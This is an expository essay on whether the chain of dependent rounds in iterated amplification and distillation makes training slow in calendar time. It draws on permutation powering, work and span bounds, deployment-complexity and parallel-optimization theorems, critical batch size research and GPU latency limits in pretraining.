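# Serial dependence and calendar time in iterated amplification and distillation

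## How amplify-and-distill training works, and why it might be slow

Amplify-and-distill training improves a machine-learning model using answers that the model itself helped produce. A model usually answers a question better when it has more computation, several copies of itself to share the work, a search procedure, or a person to direct it than when it has to answer in one go. Using such help to get better answers is called *amplification*. The amplified system is slow and uses a lot of computation because it calls the model many times for each answer, so developers then train a model to give those answers directly, in one call. This step is called *distillation*. A *round* consists of amplifying the current model and distilling the result into a new model, which is the starting point for the next round.

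In AI safety, the method is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It is attractive because it might fill a gap in ordinary training, which needs a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it by labeling photographs. But nobody can write down the correct design for a transit system, and waiting ten years to see how well one works is impractical. However, people can often break up a task even when they can't do it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, then keep dividing until a piece is as small as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

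Whether a developer could practically train this way depends partly on how long the rounds take if each must wait for the previous one to finish.

### The 2018 scheme

The standard version comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). It uses a human expert H and a model X. H receives a question and asks a helpful subquestion, which a copy of X answers. H then asks another subquestion, which may use the first answer. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. H and the copies of X together make up the amplified system, written Amplify^H(X). Supervised learning then trains X to predict the amplified system's answer from the question alone.

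At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then delegate such questions to X and answer slightly harder ones, which X also learns to answer. Throughout training, the amplified system is only a little better than X, and X is always catching up with it. Christiano and colleagues point out that even inefficient amplification is useful, because if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, X can already learn from them.

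The scheme trains a second model, H′, to imitate how the human, H, splits questions and combines answers. H′ then produces X's training data in H's place, which largely keeps the human from slowing down training. H′ has much less to learn than X because it never has to solve a whole task.

The clearest definition of a round is in Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. They sort tasks into levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder than the last. People provide answers for T₀ and demonstrations of how to break a task at one level into tasks at the level below. In the amplification step of round n, the model solves tasks in Tₙ by splitting them into tasks in Tₙ₋₁, which it can already answer directly. In the distillation step it trains on those solutions until it can answer Tₙ directly as well. (In practice, they add,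 the learning of decompositions and the learning of harder tasks would go on in parallel.)

Distillation keeps the computation manageable, because each round needs only one layer of splitting. Without it, every hard question would have to be broken down all the way to T₀, through a tree of subquestions that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But distillation loses some accuracy. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a long summary that includes Christiano's own comments, describes amplification as raising a system's ability from X to X + a and distillation as lowering it to X + a − d, so a round is worth doing only if a is larger than d. This isn't guaranteed. Evans and colleagues warn that a single call to a model cannot in general reproduce an exponential tree of calls, and that a small neural network will fail to learn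 to multiply large integers in one call, however it is trained.

### Permutation powering, round by round

One of the five toy tasks in the 2018 experiments clearly shows the dependence between rounds. A permutation σ of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to an item, with no two going to the same one. The notation σᵏ(x) means the item reached by starting at x and applying σ k times. The model has to find σᵏ(x) for any k from 2 to 63.

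As a small illustration, suppose that σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 5. Then σ²(1) is 2 and σ⁴(1) is 5. To find σ⁴(1) one can take four single steps, or one can take a double step from 1 to 2 and then another double step from 2 to 5. The second way works for any even power, and an odd power needs only one more single step:

- σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

These two lines are H's entire method. In the experiments, a short hand-written program stood in for H, so they provide no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. H can look up a single step, σ(x), and always gets the correct answer, but it is never given the whole permutation and has to query X for anything more. X is given the whole permutation as a list of pairs and has to produce σᵏ(x) in one go. Since Christiano and colleagues drew the permutations at random, X can't succeed by memorising a table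 of answers and has to learn some way of working them out.

The halving rule sorts the powers into five levels: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. Halving any power and dropping any remainder gives a power one level down. The experimenters drew questions from each level with equal probability, which ensured that X also practiced on the subquestions.

Suppose, as an idealization, that training ran in strictly separate rounds and that distillation was perfect. In the actual experiment, the processes ran side by side.

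| Round | How H obtains the new answers | Powers X can answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or three look-ups of σ, with no help from X | 2–3 |
| 2 | Two calls to X on powers 2–3, and a look-up if the power is odd | 2–7 |
| 3 | Two calls to X on powers 4–7, and a look-up if odd | 2–15 |
| 4 | Two calls to X on powers 8–15, and a look-up if odd | 2–31 |
| 5 | Two calls to X on powers 16–31, and a look-up if odd | 2–63 |

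Computing σ¹³(x), for example, belongs to round 3. H asks X for σ⁶(x), receives some item y, asks X for σ⁶(y), and looks up one further step. This is quick if X can already compute sixth powers. After round 1, X can compute only squares and cubes, and its answer for σ⁶(x) is still no better than a guess, so the target for σ¹³(x) would be wrong and X would learn the wrong answer. Having a thousand times as many machines would not fix this, because the extra targets would be wrong too.

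H could get round this by splitting σ⁶ further, into two cubes, and the cubes into single steps. That gives a correct answer without waiting for round 2, but it loses the saving in computation that distillation was meant to provide. A full expansion of σ⁶³(x) takes 63 look-ups, while the round-by-round method takes two calls to X and one look-up. The extra work is negligible for permutations of 64 items, but it would matter much more for a problem whose tree of subquestions has billions of branches. How many rounds extra computation can save is a separate question.

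Game-playing programs used the same loop before 2018. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration and used it to learn the board game Hex. The amplifier is a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. A neural network, the "apprentice", learns to pick the search's moves without searching, then guides the next search, which makes that search stronger. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, works on the same principle, and *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post of October 2017, presented it as a proof of concept for amplification in general. In both programs the rules of the game determine the winner, which gives the search an external objective. The 2018 scheme has no such objective, and its only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how H splits questions and combines answers. Recent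 research still refers to Expert Iteration, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) presents it as background to work on training language models to reason.

### A method can be affordable and still too slow

Safety researchers want a method that developers would use, so they ask what developers would give up by choosing it over the alternatives. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls one part of this question *training competitiveness*. A training procedure has it if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could carry it out "without completely throwing away that lead". The paper separately considers performance competitiveness, which concerns how useful the finished system is.

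A developer with plenty of money can still lose its lead if its training takes too long. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and an ordinary training run takes three months. An amplify-and-distill run uses the same total computation and costs the same, but it consists of ten month-long rounds that can't overlap. If the leader starts an amplify-and-distill run today, it finishes in ten months. The rival starts an ordinary run in six months and finishes in nine, a month before the leader. A larger budget would have helped the leader only if it could have shortened the individual rounds.

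The essay *three kinds of competitiveness* separates cost from date. A system is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run than its rivals, and date-competitive if it can exist about as soon as they do. In one scenario, the first system past a certain threshold quickly pulls away from all others, so a project loses by taking 100 days longer to build its system, even though that system is twice as capable at half the price. In another, AI takes over the economy gradually across several decades, and the date hardly matters. A commenter who already used the term "training competitiveness" says that it corresponds broadly to cost and date together.

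The essay rates IDA as "decently date-competitive" and considers its cost a bigger problem, though it offers such ratings only as quick impressions. When Hubinger applied his own test to a version of iterated amplification, he worried about whether imitation gives a rich enough signal for efficient learning and whether models would ever pass the safety checks between rounds. He did not discuss the length of the chain of rounds, so the objection from calendar time needs a separate argument.

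### The claim in premises

Two sentences in the annotated summary of Christiano's agenda show how far apart people can be on this. Its main text allows that the process of iteration might take years, decades or even millennia, or else only days, minutes or seconds. Christiano's inserted comment replies that iteration should run in parallel with the training of the model, so that "it takes exactly as long as ML training". Neither remark comes with a calculation. To see what would have to be true for the rounds to cause a serious delay, it helps to set the worry out as an argument:

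1. A round's training targets need the model that the previous round produced.
2. A round has a minimum duration that more hardware cannot remove.
3. Useful results need many rounds.

Therefore the calendar time of the training grows with the number of rounds, however much hardware the developer has.

If training takes R rounds, each round lasts at least m days, and no round can begin before the previous one ends, then training takes at least R × m days. Whether real training meets these conditions is open to dispute.

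The table above makes the first premise look obvious because it assumes that X learns each level completely before anyone uses it for the next. Real models learn gradually. A half-trained X that gets most sixth powers right might already give targets for thirteenth powers that are good enough to learn from, so the second round could overlap with the third. How accurate the targets must be is an empirical question, and Christiano's reply seems to depend on the answer.

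Much of a round can run in parallel, since H can put thousands of separate questions to thousands of copies of X at once. But some steps must run in sequence. H cannot ask for σ⁶(y) before X has returned y, and a model in training takes its updates one after another. The second premise requires these sequential steps to take long enough to matter, and nothing so far shows whether they take minutes or months.

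The third premise depends on how much a single round can achieve. Anthony and colleagues observe that the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much the new apprentice can gain in one iteration, so a weak amplifier means a long series of small gains. In permutation powering, a favorable case, each round doubles the range of powers, and five rounds cover everything up to 63. Nobody has a comparable count of rounds for designing a transit system.

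The argument needs all three premises. A thousand rounds of a minute each would finish within a day, and a developer with a six-month lead might be able to accept two rounds of a month each. Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the calendar time grows, not that it exceeds the time other training methods take, since those methods also have steps that must wait for one another. The next sections test each premise separately and then compare amplify-and-distill with other methods.

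## Why more machines cannot remove a chain of dependent rounds

The argument from calendar time depends on the difference between how much computation a training method needs and how much of it has to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difference with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle. Extra solvers speed up the stack because each can work alone on a puzzle or a blank, but they don't speed up the hard puzzle, where every blank depends on the others.

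### Work and span

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation with two numbers. The *work* W is the total computation it needs, measured here in machine-days, regardless of how many machines share it. The *span* S is the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps, which is how long the computation would take with unlimited machines.

Let T be the time from start to finish on P machines. In one day, P machines can do at most P machine-days of work, so T is at least W/P. The steps on the longest chain have to run one after another on any number of machines, so T is also at least S. Both limits hold at once:

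T ≥ max(W/P, S)

A schedule gets close to this limit if it never leaves a machine idle while a step is ready to run, ignoring the time machines spend exchanging data. All the machines can be busy for at most W/P days before the work runs out. Whenever a machine is idle, every step that could run is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most S days in total. The whole job therefore takes at most W/P + S days, which is never more than twice the lower limit.

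Adding machines reduces W/P but does not change S, so once P is well above W/S, adding more saves almost no time. Faster machines shorten every step in the chain, and for this reason Liu and colleagues suggest that hardware designers should invest in faster processors as well as more parallel ones.

### Ten rounds against one run

Take an amplify-and-distill run of K rounds in strict sequence. Round i has some work wᵢ, which any number of machines can share, and a floor sᵢ, which is the time the round would still take on unlimited machines. (The next section looks at what makes up the floor.) The total time is the sum over all rounds:

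T = (w₁/P + s₁) + … + (w_K/P + s_K) = W/P + (s₁ + … + s_K)

As P grows, W/P goes to zero and T approaches the sum of the floors.

Suppose ten rounds each need 1,000 machine-days and take at least one day, however many machines are used. A single training run could need the same 10,000 machine-days but have a minimum duration of only one day.

| Machines | Ten rounds (days) | Single run (days) | Ratio |
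|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 101 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.01 | 1.01 | 9.9 |

The ten-round run takes nine days longer in every row because it has nine more one-day floors. On 100 machines, nine days make little difference to a run of more than three months. On 10,000 machines, the developer waits five and a half times as long as it would for the single run. The relative delay therefore grows with the number of machines, so a small research group might never notice a dependence that matters a good deal to a developer with a huge cluster. The absolute delay depends only on the floor and the number of rounds. If the floor were a month instead of a day, the gap would be nine months on any number of machines.

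Amdahl's law expresses this limit on parallel computing as a speedup. If a fraction f of a job's running time on one machine is strictly sequential, then P machines can make the job at most 1/(f + (1 − f)/P) times as fast, and no number of machines can make it more than 1/f times as fast. On one machine, the ten-round run would take 10,010 days, of which ten are sequential. Those ten days are only about a tenth of one percent of the total, but they cap the speedup at 1,001, compared with 10,001 for the single run.

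Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size as the hardware grows. A developer with a hundred times as many machines may prefer to give each round a hundred times as much work. Ten rounds of 100,000 machine-days on 10,000 machines take 110 days, and a single run with the same total work takes 101, so the penalty is back to 9%. The relative penalty therefore depends on how much work each machine does in each round. It becomes severe only if the developer uses new hardware to finish sooner rather than to train something bigger, and a developer in a race could want either.

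### Cost, barriers and slow answers

Several other features of amplify-and-distill training can look like serial dependence, and they need different remedies.

Total cost does not determine how long a run takes. The two runs in the table cost the same but take different amounts of time, and runs with different costs can take the same time. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning, because they had to generate the training targets as well as learn from them. Training still took the same wall-clock time because a second worker generated the data in parallel. When extra work can run in parallel like this, paying for more machines can keep it from adding time.

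A *barrier* is a point where all work waits until the current round or batch is complete. Suppose 999 of a round's 1,000 targets are ready after an hour and the last takes a day. With a barrier, the next round cannot start until the last target is ready, even if hardly any of that round depends on it. A developer can remove a barrier by reorganizing the work. Christiano and colleagues had none, because they generated answers and trained both models at the same time, but they still needed a usable answer for a sixth power before they could produce a target for a thirteenth power. The formula for K rounds includes a barrier after each one, so it overstates the time if rounds can overlap. A later section examines by how much.

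A single amplified answer can also be slow to produce, because the system answers its subquestions in order. Suppose an answer takes an hour and a round needs a million answers. A million copies of the system can produce them all in the same hour, so this adds one hour to the round's minimum time and ten hours to a run of ten rounds. Faster answers would save those ten hours, but the third round still could not begin until the second had produced a model.

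### A case where the chain is provably necessary

The bound T ≥ S applies to one procedure. Another procedure for the same task may have a much shorter chain, so proving that the chain is necessary requires showing that every procedure for the task has one at least as long.

The closest result comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied situations in which data is easy to collect but changing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is slow. A hospital, for example, has to check a new treatment policy before using it, but can then collect data from many patients at once. The *deployment complexity* of a learning algorithm is the number of times, K, that it must deploy a policy before it can return one that is close to the best possible.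 In each deployment it can collect up to N trajectories, or complete passes through the environment. It must decide how to act, possibly with random choices, before the deployment begins, and the results can influence only later deployments. Each deployment therefore corresponds to a round, and its N trajectories are the work that can run in parallel.

The environment is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action. Here H is the number of steps in a trajectory, not the human expert.

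The hard environments in the proof work like a maze with about H layers. Each layer has d doors, of which one leads to the next layer and the rest lead to dead ends. Rewards along the way are the same everywhere, and a dead end finishes with a coin toss between a good and a bad outcome. Near the last layer, one door leads to a coin that is slightly biased towards the good outcome. Finding the best policy means finding that door, and nothing along the way indicates where it is.

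Suppose d is 10 and the agent sends a million trajectories through the maze at random. About 100,000 get past the first layer, 10,000 past the second, and roughly one past the sixth. After the deployment the agent knows the way through six layers, so it can send the next million straight to that point and explore about six more. The proof makes this precise. Huang and colleagues call the limit of what the agent knows the "information boundary", and show that each deployment can push it forward by only about log_d(NH) layers, where log_d(NH) is the power to which d must be raised to give NH. For any algorithm, unless

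K > (H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉),

there is an environment in which the algorithm has at least a 1/(2e) chance, or about 18%, of returning a policy that falls short of the required accuracy. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

With d = 10, H = 100 and a million trajectories per deployment, NH is 10⁸ and its logarithm is 8. K must then be more than 98/16, or about 6.1, so the agent needs at least 7 deployments. The rough count of six layers at a time gives 16 or 17, but the proven minimum is lower because the proof leaves a margin for lucky deployments. With a thousand times as many trajectories per deployment, the logarithm is 11 and K must be more than 98/22, or about 4.5, which lowers the minimum from 7 deployments to 5.

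Parallel work can replace the chain completely, but only with exponentially many trajectories, so that the agent could try every sequence of doors at once and finish in one deployment. In this example, the bound allows a single deployment only when N exceeds 10⁴⁷. Huang and colleagues exclude this by requiring N to be polynomial in the size of the problem, so N can grow like a fixed power of d or H but not like d raised to the power H. They note that without this restriction the problem has degenerate, impractical solutions.

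Their lower bound is also close to the best possible, because they give an algorithm that needs only H deployments, exploring one layer in each, provided the agent can reach every part of the environment often enough to learn about it. The algorithm relies on mixing different policies within a deployment. If each deployment must use one deterministic policy, the corresponding bound is K > (d − 1)(H − 1)/2, or at least 446 deployments in the example. A huge batch helps only if its runs differ, since a million repetitions of one route through the maze reveal little more than a single door.

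### What carries over to amplification

The maze resembles permutation powering, where each round of training can reach only as far as the previous round's answers allow, but the proof for the maze depends on the agent lacking information. However much the agent computes, it cannot work out which door leads onward, because the answer is in an environment it has not yet visited.

An amplified answer needn't involve such an environment. In permutation powering, the list of pairs and the halving rule are available before training starts, and together they determine every answer. Christiano and colleagues describe the fully trained agent as approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human expert. If such a team can answer a question by passing subquestions to its members, somebody with enough computation could simulate the team and get the final training targets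 without any intermediate model. The deployment theorem therefore does not prove that amplify-and-distill training needs a chain of rounds.

This objection seems correct, but simulating the whole team brings back the exponential tree of subquestions that distillation avoids. Christiano and colleagues report that direct recursion was inefficient for all five of their toy tasks. A developer with a realistic budget can expand a few layers of the tree and merge a few rounds, as a later section discusses, but cannot expand the whole tree if it is deep. This limit comes from the amount of computation required, so it would not hold for any task where someone found a more efficient way to compute the answers.

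Real amplification may also need information that does not exist in advance. H′, the expert's imitator, has to predict how the expert will react to the answers that X provides. Christiano and colleagues had to keep updating H′ throughout training because those answers change as X improves. Their expert was a stand-in program that anyone could have run ahead of time. With a real person, the only way to learn how she would handle the subanswers of a much better model may be to build that model and show her some. The same applies to a model that runs laboratory experiments or talks to customers as part of its amplification. In such cases, more computation alone will not supply the missing information. How much of it one round could supply is unknown, since nobody has shown that real tasks reveal as little as the maze, where a wrong door gives no clue about the right one.

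### When all the information is available

Some computations seem to need many steps in sequence, even when every fact is available at the start. A problem counts as efficiently parallel if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's length. P is the class of problems that one machine can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is *P-complete* if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The standard example of a P-complete problem is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates, in which each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed it.

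One of the five toy tasks from 2018 has this form. X receives 64 assignments and has to find the value of one variable. Each assignment either gives a variable a fixed value or computes it from two other variables by a rule f. If f behaves like a suitable logic gate, the list of assignments is a circuit, so the problem for lists of any length is P-complete. By contrast, permutation powering doesn't need a long chain of dependent steps, although applying the permutation σ one step at a time creates one. A program that holds all of σ can combine it with itself to get σ², combine that with itself to get σ⁴, and reach σ³² in five such steps, handling all 64 items in parallel each time.

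Planning in a known environment appears to be sequential in the worst case. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that computing the best policy for a fully specified Markov decision process is P-complete, so highly parallel algorithms for it most likely don't exist. This holds whether the process runs for a fixed number of steps or forever. If every action has only one possible outcome, however, parallel algorithms can find the best policy very fast. This difficulty is separate from the one in the maze, where anyone with a map could read off the route at once, because here the planner has a full description of the process and still seems to need a long calculation.

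These results are about the hardest instances and exact answers. Liu and colleagues argue that sequential computation matters for many machine-learning problems. They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most instances in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. But they also cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority votes over several attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, using the same total number of tokens. So the limits of parallel computation may well matter for real questions.

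The bigger problem for calendar time is that the dependent steps in these theorems are steps of computation, not rounds of training. An ordinary processor can work through a chain of a million logic gates in well under a second. If a question requires a long calculation, a model can do it while answering by writing out its reasoning step by step, so no new model is needed for each step.

P-completeness may instead limit what distillation can achieve. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers in each call. According to Liu and colleagues, a network of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot, in general, solve inherently sequential problems in a single call, but it can if it writes out intermediate steps. Extra width can often make up for missing depth, but the width may have to grow exponentially. If the distilled model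 has to answer in one call, it will be unable to produce some of the amplified answers, no matter how many rounds are run.

### Lower bounds on the steps of training

Training is also a chain, since a model takes its updates one after another, and some theorems about this kind of chain do not depend on an unproved conjecture. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) asked whether a computer can find the lowest point of a convex function faster by testing many points at once. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima where the search could get stuck. The algorithm's only information about the function is its values at the tested points. In each round the algorithm can test polynomially many points in parallel, but it must choose them all before any of that round's results are available.

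In the worst case, parallel tests hardly help with functions that may have sharp edges. After r rounds, the remaining error is at least about GD/(2√(r + 1)), where G is the upper limit on the function's steepness and D is the width of the search region. The ordinary method, which tests one point per round, already improves at this rate, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds with or without extra machines.

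In the proof, the lowest point is hidden behind a series of blocks. A test normally reveals information about only one block. As with the layers of the maze, the algorithm gets no information about a later block until it has dealt with the earlier ones. Arkadi Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994 for a different way of measuring distance, and *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends such bounds to other geometries.

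These bounds do not set a minimum length for training a language model. A neural network's training objective isn't convex, and it is far from a worst-case function about which the algorithm knows nothing. It is also a sum over many examples, and Balkanski and Singer mention that parallel machines do help with such sums because they can process many examples within one update. The bound also covers only a limited number of rounds, roughly up to the cube root of the number of dimensions. For a trillion dimensions, their formula gives a bound that drops to zero after several hundred rounds, so it would place no limit on a longer run.

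A "round" in this theorem corresponds to a single weight update, and one distillation includes many such updates. If something similar holds for neural networks, it supports the premise that a round of amplify-and-distill training has a minimum duration, but it implies a minimum duration for an ordinary pretraining run for the same reason.

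## The shortest possible pretraining run and the shortest possible round

Language-model developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Pretraining is the obvious comparison for a series of rounds, and it is also a serial chain. In each optimizer step, the computer measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text (the *loss*) and calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would change the loss (the *gradient*). The optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The next step needs the gradient at the adjusted weights, so it cannot start until the current step has finished.

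Single-pass pretraining does not need data from the model it is training, so the text for the millionth step can be on disk before the first step starts. A round of amplify-and-distill training also runs a chain of optimizer steps, but it must wait for amplified answers as well. Whether ten rounds take much longer than one pretraining run depends on how short these waits can be.

### How bigger batches shorten the chain

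A developer can train in fewer steps by using a larger batch of text in each. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the text. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes it more accurate, which allows a bigger step, so training needs about half as many steps. Once batches are so large that two random ones would give almost the same gradient, doubling their size doubles the computation in each step but barely reduces the number of steps.

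McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let S be the number of steps (no longer the span) and E the number of examples that a model needs to reach a given performance. Then

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min is the fewest steps that would do with any batch size and E_min is the fewest examples. The *critical batch size* is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since the number of examples is the batch size B times the number of steps, the formula can be rewritten as

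- S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)
- E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

| Batch size | Steps needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| Critical | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size removes more than four fifths of the steps and requires less than twice as many examples. Increasing it further, to ten times the critical size, removes a little under half of the remaining steps and requires five and a half times as many examples. No batch size brings the number of steps below S_min.

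McCandlish and colleagues also found a way to predict the critical batch size with little compute. They measured how much the gradient varies between examples relative to the size of the average gradient, and called the result the *gradient noise scale*. Across eight tasks, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. That size ranged from tens of thousands of pictures for image recognition to millions of moments of play for a program that learned Dota 2.

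### What newer measurements changed

Later measurements on language models suggest that the noise scale is unreliable. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They continued training from copies of the models saved at different points, running each copy with several batch sizes for 2 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They looked for the largest batch size whose loss was at most 0.01 higher than that of any smaller size.

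For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues point out that the noise scale's derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used for language models, and a loss that curves equally in all directions. They then trained the smaller model, doubling the batch size two times as the critical batch size grew, and it reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

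The 2018 formula has held up better than the noise scale. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (*Power Lines*, 2025) fitted it to models of several sizes and found that it described the trade-off between steps and data well, except for very small batches. They also found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data but not with model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had reported nearly the same, with the critical batch size growing roughly as the square root of the amount of data. If so, training on a hundred times as much data takes only about ten times as many steps.

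Very small batches are a problem for the formula because it implies that a batch of one example is the most economical. In practice the best batch is much larger, and Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a law that allows for this:

loss = constant + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/S^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, S is the number of steps, and the other letters are numbers that Schaipp fitted to existing training runs. For D tokens of text, the fit gives a best batch size of about 0.67 × D^0.566 tokens. With 8 trillion tokens, that would be 13 million tokens per batch and about 600,000 steps. One weakness of the fit is that the constant came out near zero on one of the two datasets, which would mean that a perfect model could predict language without error. But the rule for batch size closely matches an earlier one from the same data.

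The new law still implies a minimum number of steps, because an infinitely large batch removes the term with M but leaves C/S^γ, which only more steps can reduce. The measurements since 2018 have thus changed how long a chain of steps developers should expect, but they should still expect one.

The critical batch size can be well above what a developer uses. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), models trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached losses within 0.004 of one another with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The smallest batch needed about 40,000 steps and the largest about 5,000, so a developer using the smallest could cut seven eighths of the sequential steps with almost no change in loss.

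### The latency wall

The chain's duration also depends on how fast a single step can be. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked this out for training on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. They asked how large a model a developer could train in three months with unlimited GPUs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified network is a stack of L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications. In every optimizer step, the batch goes forward through the blocks to produce predictions and then backward to produce the gradient. Each multiplication needs the result of the one before, so a step contains at least 2L sequential multiplications in each direction, or 4L altogether. On one type of GPU, even tiny matrices took about 4.5 microseconds to multiply, and passing a result between GPUs also takes microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph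 allow a total delay, or *latency*, of t = 9 microseconds per multiplication.

The minimum time for the run then follows in three steps:

1. One optimizer step takes at least 4 × L × t.
2. Training on D tokens with b tokens in each batch takes D/b optimizer steps.
3. A well-known rule of thumb, the Chinchilla scaling law, puts the most economical amount of data at about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N.

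The training time must therefore be at least 80 × N × L × t/b.

With 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run can train a model with at most about 440 trillion parameters. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so this model would need about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Under these assumptions, no number of GPUs can complete a larger run in three months, a limit called the *latency wall*.

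GPUs become inefficient at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, long before the wall. Spreading a matrix multiplication over more GPUs gives each one a smaller piece. Halving the sides of a square piece cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data to be moved only to a quarter, so the GPUs spend more of their time waiting for data. A developer can still go beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months by paying for more and more partly idle hardware. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote, the largest training run was about a hundredth of that size.

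Both figures are rough. The wall rises with the square of b/L, so a batch ten times as large would raise it a hundredfold. The calculation behind the lower figure assumes that the critical batch grows only as the sixth root of the computation. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account from Epoch AI, the research organization where Erdil worked, says that the roughly square-root growth measured in 2024 would move the drop in efficiency from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Faster hardware may help less, because Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant property of GPUs.

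### A floor of 2.4 hours and a run of a month

The same formula gives the minimum time for a model of ordinary size. Take 400 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens, batches of 4 million tokens, and the 120 blocks that Epoch AI uses in its version of the calculation. Each step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. The run has 2 million steps, so it takes at least 8,640 seconds, or 2.4 hours. (A model a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as many steps and take 100 days, which is how a three-month run meets the wall.)

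Larger batches reduce the minimum time further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 61-layer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that trained on 33 trillion tokens with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. That requires at least 350,000 steps, which would take a minimum of about 13 minutes by the formula. The true minimum is higher because each layer of this model performs more sequential operations than a block of the simplified network.

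Real training steps take far longer than the latency floor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, describes the training of a model with 405 billion parameters, the largest of the group. Batches in the later part of pretraining had 16 million tokens, so each step required about 6 × 405 billion × 16 million, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹, FLOP. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, each doing about 400 trillion operations per second, so a step took about 6 seconds. That is about 1,300 times the latency floor of 4.5 milliseconds for the model's 126 layers.

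Almost all of a step's time therefore goes to arithmetic that more GPUs could share. Meta's figures confirm this. With the same batch on half as many GPUs (8,192), a step would have taken about 11 seconds, so doubling the hardware made training nearly 1.9 times as fast. Throughput, the amount of arithmetic the whole cluster can do in a second, limits pretraining today, and the serial chain adds almost no time.

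The 400-billion-parameter run with the 2.4-hour floor would take 34 days on 16,384 GPUs at Llama 3's speed. Actual runs have taken similar lengths of time. The original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, according to its developers' figures in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), and Epoch AI estimates that the largest Llama 3.1 model took about two months on 16,000. Runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

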